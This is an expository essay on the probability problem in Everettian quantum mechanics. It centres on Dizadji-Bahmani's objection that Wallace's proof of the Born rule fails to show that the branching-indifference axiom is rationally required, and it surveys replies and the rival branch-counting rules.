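# Dizadji-Bahmani's objection to deriving the Born rule in Everettian quantum mechanics

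## The probability problem and Wallace's proof of the Born rule

The physicist Hugh Everett proposed Everettian quantum mechanics, better known as the many-worlds interpretation, in 1957. It is quantum mechanics without the "collapse" that textbooks attach to measurement. Its defenders read it as describing many branches, or worlds, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Its hardest philosophical difficulty concerns probability. Physicists use the Born rule to calculate the probability of each outcome, but it is unclear what such a probability could be if every outcome happens. The best-known answer comes from the philosopher of physics David Wallace, who offers a proof that a rational agent who believes the theory must bet as though the Born rule gave the probabilities. In "The Probability Problem in Everettian Quantum Mechanics Persists" (online 2013, in print 2015), Foad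 Dizadji-Bahmani argues that Wallace has not shown this, because he does not show that rationality requires one of the proof's axioms.

### From superposition to branches

An electron has a property that physicists call spin. Anyone who measures it along a vertical axis gets one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, however, the electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines the two:

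α |up⟩ + β |down⟩

The angled brackets denote a state. The numbers α and β, which may be complex, are the amplitudes of the two components. The squared modulus of an amplitude, |α|² or |β|², is the component's weight, and the weights add up to 1. An electron with weight 2/3 on up and 1/3 on down can have amplitudes √(2/3) and √(1/3). The components can interfere, reinforcing or cancelling each other as overlapping waves do. Experiments detect this interference, so a superposition is more than ignorance about which component is real.

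Textbooks give two rules for how such a state changes. Between measurements, it evolves deterministically under the Schrödinger equation. When measured, it collapses at random to a single component, and the Born rule says that the probability of each outcome equals its weight. This second rule connects the mathematics to what experimenters observe. Experiments have confirmed its predictions to as many as 13 decimal places, as Adlam and Barandes (2026) point out in *Against Many Worlds*. But the textbooks never define a measurement exactly, and a measuring device consists of particles that should themselves obey the Schrödinger equation.

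Everett dropped the collapse and kept the equation. Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, sets out what follows. A working device ends up reading "up" if the electron is up and "down" if the electron is down. The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a superposition of starting states evolves into the matching superposition of end states. So the device, and then the person who looks at it, finish like this:

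α |up⟩|device reads up⟩|observer sees up⟩ + β |down⟩|device reads down⟩|observer sees down⟩

Nothing in the equation removes either component. Each contains an observer who sees one definite result, and as long as the components do not interfere, neither observer notices the other. The original observer now has two successors, or future selves.

The two components do not interfere because of decoherence. Light and air molecules constantly scatter off the device, in ways that depend on where its pointer is. Very quickly, the two components differ in the states of an enormous number of particles, and interference between them becomes too small to observe. Each component then evolves almost exactly as if the other did not exist. A branch is a part of the quantum state that behaves in this way, like a separate, nearly classical world, and its weight is the squared modulus of its amplitude. This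 account requires no extra physics. Branching happens continuously and everywhere, not just in laboratories, and the physics does not settle how finely to divide the state into branches.

Some critics think the argument is already circular at this stage. Decoherence makes interference tiny but never exactly zero, and Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault object that neglecting small amplitudes requires first assuming that they mean small probabilities. Franklin (2024), in *Incoherent? No, Just Decoherent*, accepts that answering them with a proof of the Born rule would be bootstrapping. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, gives a better answer. One can follow the peaks of the quantum state, include the measuring device in the calculation, and check whether its pointer position depends on the small terms, without reading any amplitude as a probability. Wallace's proof assumes that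 branches exist, so it needs some answer of this kind to succeed.

### Two questions about probability

The probability problem has two parts. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, calls them the incoherence problem and the quantitative problem.

The incoherence problem is that it's unclear what probability could mean if every outcome occurs. Someone who knows the electron's state knows that one successor will see up and another will see down, so what has a probability of 2/3? Adlam and Barandes compare the situation to a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but nothing has a 43% probability until someone draws a marble, and in Everettian quantum mechanics nothing corresponds to the draw, because all the branches exist.

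Everettians usually respond by looking for something the agent can be uncertain about. Saunders describes an observer who closes her eyes during the measurement. Afterwards she has two successors on different branches, and neither knows the result. Each can have a self-locating credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 about which branch she is on. Baxter (2026) compares this to a card game in *Does Probability Require a Single History?* If a dealer shuffles the four aces and gives one to each of four players, one of them is certain to get the ace of spades, yet each has a 1/4 chance of getting it. Baxter admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the players are four people before the deal, while an observer's successors all continue one person. He also adds the Born rule to the theory as a postulate, as collapse theories do, rather than deriving it.

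The remaining, quantitative problem is to explain why an outcome's probability should equal its weight and not, say, its share of the branches. Appealing to observed frequencies does not solve it. After N spin measurements, there is a branch for each of the 2^N sequences of results. Everett showed that as N grows, the total weight of the branches whose frequencies depart from the Born rule approaches zero. But those branches still exist, and their low weight is a reason to disregard them only if weight already measures probability. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace (2005) concedes that such arguments risk circularity, but adds that frequency theories of ordinary probability have the same problem.

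In their March 2026 survey article, *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, Blackshaw and Franklin call probability in Everettian theories "strongly contested". They cannot tell whether the many proposed solutions support or undermine one another. In July 2026, Adlam and Barandes went further and argued that no route to the Born rule can work in Everettian quantum mechanics, whether one postulates the rule, deduces it or infers it from past experience. The October 2026 version of Baxter's paper is partly a reply to them.

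### From probability to rational bets

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch asked how a rational person who believes quantum theory would bet, instead of trying to say what probability is.

The idea has a long history in decision theory. Decision theorists assign each reward a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. They then rank bets by expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of each reward by its probability and adding up the results. The standard justification for choosing this way is a representation theorem, of which Leonard Savage's, from 1954, is the classic example. Suppose that an agent has preferences over a sufficiently rich set of bets, and that these preferences meet certain conditions, such as preferring *a* to *c* whenever one prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. Then there is exactly one probability function, and essentially one utility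 function, for which the agent always prefers the bet with the higher expected utility. The theorist can therefore derive the probabilities from the preferences instead of assuming them. On this approach, thinking rain more likely than snow means preferring a bet on rain to a bet on snow at the same stake.

But such a representation theorem does not determine the probabilities. An agent who assigns probability 99/100 to heads for an apparently fair coin violates none of the conditions. Philosophers usually address this with a separate postulate, the Principal Principle, which says that credences should match known objective chances. Deutsch thought that quantum theory made this postulate unnecessary. In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, Deutsch (1999) argued that a decision maker who accepts the non-probabilistic part of the theory "necessarily makes decisions as if" the Born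 rule were true.

Within months of Deutsch's derivation, Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) argued in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* that it contained hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace was sympathetic to the project, but he also thought that Deutsch's decision-theoretic axioms were implausibly strong and that the argument needed an explicit commitment to Everett's theory. He reworked the proof several times, and his 2009 version lists every assumption so that critics can identify exactly which one they reject.

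### The axioms

Wallace's agent knows that Everettian quantum mechanics is true and knows the weight of each outcome. The agent chooses between acts, such as preparing an electron, measuring it and paying out according to the result. Each step is a physical process, so a single deterministic transformation of the quantum state can represent the whole act. Wallace groups states that differ only in microscopic detail into macrostates, and groups macrostates into rewards, so that the agent cares only about which reward each successor receives.

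The richness axioms concern which acts are available. They allow an agent to deliver any reward on any branch, split a branch into further branches with any chosen weights, and erase all record of how a reward came about. A further continuity condition makes an act available if it is close enough to an available one.

The rationality axioms constrain what the agent may prefer:

- *Ordering*: the agent can rank all available acts, with ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive.
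- *Diachronic consistency*: the agent's present preferences agree with those of the agent's future selves. If, after some act, every successor would rather do V than W, the agent already prefers that act followed by V to that act followed by W.
- *Microstate indifference*: the agent does not care about microscopic differences within a macrostate.
- *Branching indifference*: the agent does not care about branching that leaves the rewards of all future selves unchanged.
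- *State supervenience*: preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce, whatever the route to them.
- *Solution continuity*: if the agent prefers one act to another, a sufficiently small change to either act does not alter the preference.

Ordering and diachronic consistency are general principles, which Wallace defends as conditions of being an agent at all. Plans take time to carry out, and a person whose later selves routinely worked against earlier plans could not carry out any. If diachronic consistency failed in a universe that branches constantly, such conflict would be everywhere.

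The formal version of branching indifference is broader than its name suggests. It requires the agent to be indifferent between doing nothing and any act that keeps the agent's state within the same reward. Mandolesi observes that this wording does not refer to branching, and that Wallace applies the axiom to erasures as well as to splits.

### Games C and D

Wallace begins with two equally weighted outcomes. Game A pays a reward on the first, and game B pays the same reward on the second. Suppose that after the payout every successor erases the record of the outcome, leaving only the reward or its absence. Both games then produce the same state, with a reward on a branch of weight 1/2 and no reward on another branch of weight 1/2. The successors do not mind the erasure (branching indifference), so the original agent does not mind it either (diachronic consistency). Since the erased games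 produce the same state, the agent is indifferent between them (state supervenience), and therefore also between A and B (ordering).

Unequal weights take one more device. Game C pays on an outcome of weight 2/3. Game D has three outcomes of weight 1/3 each and pays on two of them:

C: √(2/3) |+⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/3) |−⟩|no reward⟩

D: √(1/3) |+⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/3) |0⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/3) |−⟩|no reward⟩

The argument that a rational agent must value them equally runs as follows.

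1. On C's reward branch, the successor makes a further measurement with two equally weighted results, X and Y, and nothing at stake. The state |+⟩|reward⟩ becomes √(1/2) |X⟩|reward⟩ + √(1/2) |Y⟩|reward⟩. The richness axioms guarantee that such a measurement is available.
2. The successor had the reward before the split, and both later selves have it afterwards. **By branching indifference, the successor does not care whether the split takes place.**
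3. By diachronic consistency, the original agent is therefore indifferent between C and C with the split.
4. Since √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), C with the split has three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with the reward. D has the same pattern.
5. The two games now differ only in their records, X and Y in one and + and 0 in the other. Erasing the records, as with A and B, makes the final states identical, so C with the split ties with D.
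6. By ordering, C ties with D.

Someone who counted branches would reject step 2. The split leaves the total weight of the rewarded branches at 2/3 but raises their share of the branches from one in two to two in three, so a branch counter would prefer C with the split to C without it. Without step 2, the argument shows only that D is as good as C with the split, not that D is as good as C itself.

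The formal proof generalises the trick. Wallace takes any two acts that match in the weight they give each reward, and splits the branches of each act in the proportions found in the other. The two acts then have matching lists of branches, and erasure makes their final states identical. This establishes his equivalence lemma, that an agent must be indifferent between two acts if each reward has the same weight under both. With diachronic consistency, it follows that if two acts have the same pair of possible rewards, the agent must prefer the one that puts more weight on the better reward.

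### The Born rule theorem

The last step is to assign utilities. The better of two rewards, R, has utility 1 and the worse, S, has utility 0. A reward T in between has utility 0.6 if the agent is indifferent between getting T for certain and getting R on branches of total weight 0.6 and S on the rest. An act that gives R weight 0.2, S weight 0.3 and T weight 0.5 is then as good as one that gives R weight 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 and S the other 0.5. Every act reduces in this way to a single number, its expected utility, calculated with weights in place of probabilities.

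The Born rule theorem is the general result. If the richness axioms hold and an agent's preferences satisfy the rationality axioms, then there is a utility function on rewards, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when its weight-averaged utility is higher. Wallace also constructs a small mathematical model in which all the axioms hold, so they are consistent. Mandolesi checked the formal proof line by line, found gaps, and suggested repairs, including an additional axiom, that keep its general line of argument.

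The theorem imposes a pattern of choice on agents. They may value rewards as they like, so two of them may rank the same bets differently because one hates losing money more. But an outcome of weight 2/3 must count in every agent's decisions exactly as an outcome of probability 2/3 counts for an ordinary gambler. Wallace claims only this for the proof. He sets aside, as further questions, how the result bears on the evidence for quantum mechanics and how it relates to everyday uncertainty.

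The compulsion is also only as strong as the axioms. Adlam and Barandes reject the whole strategy. They argue that the natural reason to be rational in Wallace's sense is that it makes success more probable, but nobody can give that reason before probability has a meaning. This seems too quick as an objection to ordering and diachronic consistency, since Wallace defends them on the ground that action is impossible without them, which makes no use of probability. It is much less clear whether branching indifference, the axiom used in step 2 and the one Dizadji-Bahmani disputes, has an equally good defence.

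## Whether reason requires indifference to branching

Branching indifference is not an obvious principle. Wallace himself asks why a person should not care whether there will be one of her or a thousand in ten minutes. He thinks there is a good answer, but Dizadji-Bahmani disagrees and thinks a rational person may reject the axiom.

### The structure of the objection

Dizadji-Bahmani (2015), in *The Probability Problem in Everettian Quantum Mechanics Persists*, argues that Wallace has to justify the axiom of branching indifference, which Wallace presents as a requirement of reason. He concludes that Wallace's arguments do not show that it is one. He adds that their failure does not make the axiom irrational, since a true principle can have bad arguments in its favour. He therefore also claims that branch counting, which violates the axiom, is a rational way to set one's credences. The rest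 of his paper answers Wallace's objections to branch counting, chiefly that there is no such thing as the number of branches.

The objection depends mostly on its positive claim. Wallace's theorem is about what every rational agent must do, so one rational strategy that breaks an axiom is enough to defeat it, even if following the Born rule is also rational. Dizadji-Bahmani therefore only needs to show that people in a branching universe may rationally count branches, not that they ought to. Dizadji-Bahmani (2018), in *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*, went further and called branch counting, on the face of it, the right way to set credences, because each branch is equally real.

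In a 2013 conference paper, he also rejects the argument that indifference to branching must be rational if it is the only strategy anyone could follow. He replies that other strategies are always available. A person could set her degrees of belief at whim, for instance, and they might violate branching indifference. Nobody would call this rational without positive reasons for it, and he holds indifference to the same standard. This is a fair point against arguing purely by elimination. But an agent who kept changing her degrees of belief at whim would soon break diachronic consistency, so whim is a weak rival and branch counting has to be the serious alternative.

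### Could anyone act on a preference about branching?

Wallace has two defences of the axiom that do not depend on how one thinks about uncertainty. The practical defence is that nobody could act on a preference about the amount of branching, because branching is uncontrollable and happens all the time. Wallace raises two objections to such a preference. First, an agent who cared about branching would have to keep track of countless microscopic events, such as radioactive decays, that have no detectable effect on her. Second, the consequences of her choices would never settle, so to compare two options she would have to work out how much branching each would cause over the entire lifetime of the universe.

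Both objections assume that a rational strategy must be one that somebody could carry out, at least in an idealised form. Wallace writes that he had taken this for granted and was surprised that others did not. He gives two reasons for it. First, decision theory is partly advice and partly an idealised description of how people choose, and it can be neither if it requires something wildly beyond anyone's abilities. The second reason concerns what it is to want something. Suppose a man says he wants, other things being equal, to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nothing he does could bring him even slightly closer to this goal, so he will choose his dates on other grounds. Wallace suggests that those grounds are his actual desires and that the prime number is at best an impossible dream.

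The example is old, and Wallace may no longer stand by it. It appears in his published paper on subjective likelihood and in *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that he keeps online with a warning not to assume he still endorses it.

A goal can be rational even if nobody can reliably achieve it, as long as there is some evidence about which acts serve it. Wallace compares a strategy that is rational but impossible to the advice that a trader should always buy shares that are going to rise. No trader can follow that rule, but it is rational to want shares that rise, and a trader can pursue that goal by buying the shares that seem likeliest to go up. The man with the prime-number preference has no evidence about which acts would serve it. The practical defence works only if people also have no evidence about which acts would serve a preference about the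 amount of branching. Wallace thinks they have none, and says that no strategy can even approximate caring about branch number.

Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, identifies two assumptions the defence needs. One is that an agent's desires depend on how she is disposed to act across all the circumstances she could face. The other, which he calls branching homogeneity, is that no physically possible act leads to more or less branching than any other. If both hold, Wilson agrees that no rational agent can prefer one available act to another because of the branching it causes. She could still idly wish for more branches, but the axiom concerns only choices between acts.

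However, homogeneity is doubtful, because branching may happen everywhere and still happen more in some places than in others. Chaotic processes are one of its main sources, so an act that changes where they occur might change how much branching follows. Physicists have no natural measure of the amount of branching, but Wilson sees no reason to rule one out. Unless someone rules it out, the practical defence shows only that we cannot get an exact count. Not knowing the amount of branching is no reason to be indifferent to it, just as not knowing next year's prices is no reason for a trader to be indifferent to them.

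### Is the number of branches an artefact?

Wallace's other defence, which would make the ignorance irrelevant, is that the physics itself contains neither a well-defined number of branches nor a series of separate branching events that one could count. Every act in his decision theory leads to a definite number of branches, but only because the modeller has to choose how finely to divide the quantum state, and decoherence leaves that choice open. A preference for more branches would therefore reflect a feature of the model rather than anything in the world.

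This defence depends on the kind of branching that quantum mechanics describes. In his unpublished paper, Wallace imagines a simpler universe that splits into a definite number of copies as a basic fact of its physics. He says that an inhabitant who wanted as many successors as possible would not seem at all unreasonable, and his only objections to her preference are the practical ones. He thinks indifference is unavoidable in Everettian quantum mechanics, where branches belong to a higher-level, approximate description. So even on Wallace's account, reason requires indifference only of someone who knows that branch number is not a real quantity. This is not a flaw in the proof, since Wallace's agent knows the physics, but the axiom is only as secure as the claim that branches have no definite number.

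If that claim is true, the defence succeeds, as Wilson grants. But he points out that an indefinite number is not the same as no number. There is no exact number of hairs at which a person stops being bald, yet one can sensibly prefer not to be bald. Similarly, a person may definitely have more than one successor even if it is indefinite how many. If one act would give her many more successors than another on every reasonable way of drawing the boundaries, she could prefer it without an exact figure for either. The artefact defence has to exclude such comparisons as well as exact counts.

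### Uncertainty or several futures

Dizadji-Bahmani argues that branch counting is rational on either of two views of an upcoming measurement. On the subjective uncertainty view, I should expect to become one of my successors, but I do not know which. On the objective determinism view, I know exactly what will happen. I will have several successors, and if their interests conflict, as when I bet on one outcome, I have to decide how to balance them. Wallace considers objective determinism almost impossible to reject, because it only restates the physics. It is controversial whether subjective uncertainty is also legitimate. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks it is incoherent, because an observer who knows the quantum state and her own place in it has nothing left to be uncertain about.

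Dizadji-Bahmani's stated reason for counting branches, that all are equally real, suggests an argument for each viewpoint, reconstructed here rather than quoted. Under subjective uncertainty, I could end up on any of several equally real branches, and nothing I can observe favours one of them. So I divide my credence equally. In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja, who defends a version of branch counting, says this is perhaps the most natural way to set credences when the world branches. Under objective determinism, my successors are all equally real people, and none of them can detect the weight of his own branch. So I give their interests equal importance, and a bet that rewards two successors out of three is better than one that rewards one out of two.

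Wallace replies that, under subjective uncertainty, branching indifference follows trivially. Suppose an experimenter hides a randomiser inside a measuring device. If the result is heads, the randomiser also displays a number between one and a million, which the agent does not care about and will probably never see. Described from outside, she now has a million successors who see heads and one who sees tails. From her own point of view, she will see either heads or tails, and if she sees heads, there is a further fact she neither knows nor cares about. Decision theory already implies that dividing an outcome into equally valuable parts makes no difference to a choice. In the unpublished paper, Wallace argues more briefly that if all the successors will get the same reward whether or not the branching occurs, the agent is choosing between two acts that are certain to give her that reward,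 so she must be indifferent.

This reply works when the reward is certain, but a branch counter can agree with it in that case. If every branch contains the reward, the proportion that contain it is 100% both before and after the split, so neither her credence in getting the reward nor the value of her situation changes.

The reply is much weaker when only some of the successors get the reward. The randomiser raises a branch counter's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1,000,000/1,000,001, so she now regards a bet on heads as almost certain to win. Wallace's theorem about equally valuable parts does not help here, because it assumes that heads keeps the same probability when somebody divides it up, which a branch counter denies.

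There are therefore two ways to resist Wallace's argument about games C and D. Someone who values extra successors for their own sake rejects the claim that the successor with the reward is indifferent to splitting. Someone who counts branches only to set her credences can accept that claim but reject Wallace's inference that the original agent must be indifferent too, because by her count the split makes the reward more likely. This fits Wallace's own diagnosis that branch counting violates branching indifference and diachronic consistency in combination.

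Whether branch counting violates branching indifference, as Dizadji-Bahmani claims, thus depends on how the axiom is read. The claim is true if the axiom covers a bet that only some of the successors win, because splitting one of the winners changes nobody's reward but makes the branch counter value the bet more highly. It is false of the formal axiom in Wallace's proof, which applies only when the agent's state stays within a single reward. An agent who cares only about rewards and sets her credences by counting branches satisfies that axiom. She instead violates diachronic consistency, which is harder to give up. This weakens the objection as he states it.

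This does not mean that Wallace has established the axiom. His reply is available only to those who accept subjective uncertainty, and Wilson notes that Wallace later stopped relying on it. Wallace came to think that probability does not require uncertainty. Under objective determinism, more branching means more people whose interests the agent might care about, so Wallace has to rely instead on the practical and artefact defences.

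### Wilson's defence

Wilson doubts Wallace's defences of branching indifference, but he accepts the axiom and offers a new argument for it. Mandolesi, in a second paper on Wallace's proof, is therefore only half right to list Wilson among the critics of its axioms.

He begins with a reason to reject it, which he calls the ethical objection. Suppose that God offers to create copies of our solar system in distant parts of the universe, where we could never interact with them. If their inhabitants would be reasonably happy, many theories of population ethics imply that we have a reason to accept. According to the objection, it should make no difference if the copies are in other branches instead. Wilson quotes a more general slogan from the philosopher Huw Price, "Where goes ontology, there goes possible preference", which means that if the branches exist, people can care about them.

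Wilson answers with a view about possibility that he calls Indexicalism. He treats each branch as a separate possible world, whereas most philosophers treat the whole branching universe as one possible world and all its branches as parts of what is actual. On Wilson's view, "actual" works like "here", so when the inhabitants of a branch use it, it refers to that branch alone. He also holds that branches run in parallel and never share a past, though they are exactly alike up to some moment and differ afterwards. Each person therefore lives in just one branch and can be uncertain which.

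The defence of branching indifference applies to anything an agent might care about, such as whether she gets a reward. On Wilson's view, the proposition that she gets it corresponds to the set of branches in which it is true. Additional branching replaces a branch with several that match it up to a certain time. By hypothesis, these all contain the same reward as the original, so the proposition has the same truth value in each of them as it had in the original. The additional branching therefore only adds more ways for the proposition to be true, and changes nothing that she cares about.

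This also distinguishes branching from God's offer. The copies of the solar system would be part of our actual world, whereas the people in other branches are, for us, merely possible. Wilson thinks we should care only about what is actual. He admits that someone might hold an ethics that counts the good of everyone in every possible world. But he follows David Lewis, who faced the same problem in his own theory of possible worlds, in dismissing this as a philosopher's invention far removed from common sense.

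Wilson's argument works well against someone who wants more successors for their own sake, but less well against someone who counts branches to set her credences. She can agree that the number of branches containing the reward does not affect whether it is actual. But she does not know which branch is actual, and she will think the reward more likely if more of the candidate branches contain it. Wilson argues for indifference "given that" the actual world is one with a particular reward, which again makes the reward certain.

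He also does not try to show that reason compels anyone to accept Indexicalism. He says that neither physics nor pure reflection settles the choice between it and the standard view, and he recommends it because it makes sense of probability in Everettian quantum mechanics. An Everettian may find that a good reason to adopt it. But a person can reject Indexicalism without being irrational, so the argument cannot show that every rational agent must be indifferent to branching.

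### Doubts about the other axioms

Critics also dispute axioms other than branching indifference. In *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, Jansson objects to state supervenience, the axiom that preferences between acts depend only on the physical states the acts produce. If two agents start in different states but each could bring about either of the same two final states, the axiom requires them to rank those final states the same way. Wallace presents the axiom as nearly a consequence of physicalism, the view that everything about an agent depends on physical facts. But as Jansson points out, physicalism only makes an agent's preferences depend on the state she is in when she chooses, and these two agents are in different states. Adding determinism does not make preferences depend only on final states either, since different starting states can lead to the same final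 state. Wallace needs the further premise that a rational agent cares only about final states, and Jansson argues that nobody can defend this premise without first assuming something about probability.

Wallace's main argument for state supervenience is that ignoring the route to a final state is the equivalent, over time, of ignoring how finely the state branches. He says the same defense works for both. So if his case for branching indifference is weak, his case for state supervenience is weak too.

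Mandolesi objects to calling such principles "rationality axioms" because the label allows Wallace to dismiss any rival strategy as irrational just for breaking them. In ordinary decision theory, one can support an axiom by showing that people who follow it get good results more often. In a branching universe, "more often" has no agreed meaning until someone has justified a way of measuring branches. Mandolesi also finds a conflict between two of Wallace's assumptions about physics. Erasure requires two branches with different histories to end up in exactly the same microscopic state, but Wallace explains that branches stay separate because their surroundings preserve records of their different histories. This second objection seems to me to depend too much on the model's idealisations to settle the matter, but the point about the label is sound, because breaking an axiom is evidence of irrationality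 only if there is an independent reason to accept the axiom.

A more general criticism concerns additivity, the principle that the probability of a combined outcome is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, examines five derivations of the Born rule, including the one by Deutsch and Wallace, and argues that each either relies on additivity or has a serious gap without it. One example is an "Equal rule", which gives each of N outcomes a probability of 1/N. The probabilities add up to 1 within each measurement, but an outcome's total probability rises if a finer measurement divides only that outcome into parts.

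This is how a branch counter treats C and C with the split. Zhang distinguishes additivity from the requirement that a combined outcome keep its probability however finely one measures it, and the Equal rule breaks the second. In Wallace's proof, branching indifference and diachronic consistency together impose that requirement on an agent's choices. Zhang holds that Wallace's derivation works equally well without many worlds. Wallace would disagree, since he thinks that in a single world it would be absurd to be indifferent to which outcome actually occurs. But the Equal rule does show that an argument against branch counting must give the agent a reason to keep her valuation of a bet fixed when one of its outcomes divides.

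## Whether branches can be counted consistently

Wallace argues that branches cannot be counted because there is no definite number of them. He also argues that branch counting would be irrational even if there were, because the count would change in ways that should not matter to anyone.

### Is there a number of branches?

Suppose a theorist divides the positions of a pointer into cells a millimetre wide and treats each cell as a separate branch. She could equally well use cells half as wide and get twice as many branches. If she keeps halving them, neighbouring cells eventually start to interfere and stop behaving like separate worlds. But this happens gradually, so there is no finest allowed width. According to Wallace, quantum mechanics supports at most the claim that there are some versions of the agent for each outcome.

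According to Dizadji-Bahmani, the claim that branches cannot be counted could mean two things. The number of branches might be indeterminate, meaning there is no fact about how many there are, or indeterminable, meaning there is a fact but nobody can discover it. He argues that Everettians can justify neither claim, and that neither would defeat branch counting even if it were true.

Dizadji-Bahmani has a strong case if the number of branches is merely indeterminable, because people often have to estimate numbers they cannot find out. A branch counter who thinks it equally likely that 1/2 or 2/3 of the branches show "up" can set her credence in "up" halfway between, at 7/12. But Wallace means that there is no fact to estimate, which is harder to answer. Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, finds this position uncomfortable even for Everettians,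 and asks how the theory can imply that there are large numbers of branches if the notion of branch number makes no sense.

Khawaja shows how someone could count branches without an exact number. Suppose that the reasonable ways of drawing the boundaries put the share of "up" branches anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent can then adopt an imprecise credence, the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Alternatively, she can say that a claim about what she ought to believe is true if it holds on every reasonable way of drawing the boundaries. She must then have a credence between 0.4 and 0.6, but no exact value is definitely required. Both versions conflict with the Born rule, because the share of branches can differ from their weight. If "up" has weight 0.99, the Born rule requires a credence of 0.99, while the count may give 0.4 to 0.6.

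Khawaja compares this with the probabilities of statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat through the motion of particles. Those probabilities arguably depend on a law that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Because "very low" has no exact boundary, the probabilities may be slightly vague, but nobody thinks physicists should stop using them.

The comparison shows that vagueness alone does not make a rule incoherent, but it does not show that branch counting gives useful advice. That depends on how wide the interval is. Khawaja does not estimate the width, and decoherence does not obviously keep it narrow. If a device lights a lamp when it reads "up", the extra light scatters off everything in the room. Depending on how the boundaries between branches are drawn, the "up" side may then divide far more than the "down" side or only slightly more. An agent could not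 use an interval from nearly 0 to nearly 1 to decide which side to bet on. Dizadji-Bahmani can therefore resist the charge that counting is meaningless, but he needs the ratio of branches to be reasonably definite, even if their number is not.

### A count that changes over time

In his second objection, Wallace grants that there is a definite number of branches. An agent measures an electron's spin and receives a reward of utility *r* if the result is "up". One of the two branches has the reward, so a branch counter values the bet at *r*/2. Now suppose that a second measurement, with two outcomes and nothing at stake, follows on the "up" branch. Two of the three branches now have the reward, so she values the bet at 2*r*/3. If *r* is 60, the extra measurement raises the value from 30 to 40, although it gives nobody a better reward.

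The same thing happens to her credences if she keeps her eyes closed. After the first measurement, she gives "up" a credence of 1/2. After the second, she gives it 2/3, although she has learned nothing about the first result and knew in advance that her credence would change. Wallace objects that this violates the probability calculus. An electron that was "up" after the first measurement is certain to count as "up" later, and one that was "down" is certain not to, so the later credence should be

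(1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, also reject branch counting, but not because they think it is inconsistent. The agent's credences are coherent at each moment. Before the second measurement, she gives 1/2 both to being on an "up" branch now and to being on one later. After it, she gives 2/3 both to being on one now and to having been on one earlier. Wallace assumes in his calculation that her later credences must follow from her earlier ones, but a branch counter has no reason to accept this when the number of places she might be has changed.

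The change can still cost her money. Between the two measurements, someone offers her a bet that pays $15 if the electron is "down" and costs her $15 if it is "up", which is fair at a credence of 1/2. After the second measurement, someone offers her another bet that pays $10 on "up" and costs $20 on "down", which is fair at a credence of 2/3 in "up". If she accepts both, she loses $5 on every branch.

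Sebens and Carroll reply that the same trap exists without quantum mechanics. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil learns in his moon base that philosophers on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being the original and being the duplicate. But before the duplication, Dr. Evil was certain he was the original, so a bookmaker who offers one bet before it and another afterwards can make both men lose $100. Anyone who accepts Elga's advice must therefore accept that a rational person can sometimes fall into such a trap.

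This is a good answer to the claim that shifting credences are always irrational, but a less convincing defence of acting on branch counts. Dr. Evil is duplicated once, whereas Wallace's agents branch at least trillions of times per second. Sebens and Carroll accept that credences shifting on that scale would make deliberate action nearly impossible, but call this a danger of living in a wildly branching universe. The danger is partly exaggerated, because branching unrelated to the result divides the "up" and "down" sides alike and leaves their ratio unchanged. Only branching that depends on the result shifts the credence, but some of it seems unavoidable, since a measuring device must react differently to "up" and "down".

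### Three ways to count

A branch counter can avoid these shifts by fixing the moment at which she counts. Khawaja distinguishes three rules:

- *Naive counting*: at any time, the credence in an outcome is the number of branches with that outcome divided by the number of all the branches where the agent might be.
- *Local counting*: at each branching event, the agent divides her credence equally among the branches that the event creates. She does not recount when one of them divides later.
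- *Indexed counting*: the agent counts the branches compatible with her evidence at the time when she observes the result.

Wallace's example refutes only naive counting. Under local counting, each outcome of the first measurement gets a credence of 1/2, and the second measurement splits the credence in "up" into two quarters. The total credence in "up" is still 1/2, so the bet is worth *r*/2 with or without the second measurement.

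But local counting gives the three final branches credences of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, even though the reason for counting branches was that they are all equally real. It also makes the value of a bet depend on how the branches were produced. If a single measurement produces three branches at once, two of them with the reward, the bet is worth 2*r*/3, but if two successive measurements produce the same three branches, it is worth *r*/2. A local counter therefore violates state supervenience, Wallace's axiom that only the final physical state matters. She also needs branching to happen in separate events. Wallace points out that it is continuous, so there may be no fact about whether a device made one three-way split or two two-way splits. According to Saunders, Kelvin McQueen and Lev Vaidman have also shown that local counting would permit faster-than-light signals.

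Khawaja prefers indexed counting, and illustrates how it differs from local counting with a case he calls Delayed Observation. A device measures an electron's spin while the agent has her eyes closed. If the result is "up", the device measures a second electron. She then opens her eyes and sees the first result. Local counting gives "up" a credence of 1/2, because the first measurement created one branch of each kind. Indexed counting gives it 2/3, because there are two "up" branches and one "down" branch when she looks. If she had looked before the second measurement, both rules would have given 1/2.

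Khawaja admits that 1/2 seems more natural in Delayed Observation. He thinks this is because people imagine the probabilities as chances in the world, which could not depend on when anyone looks, whereas self-locating credences can. His main argument for counting at the moment of observation is about the accuracy of the agent's credences.

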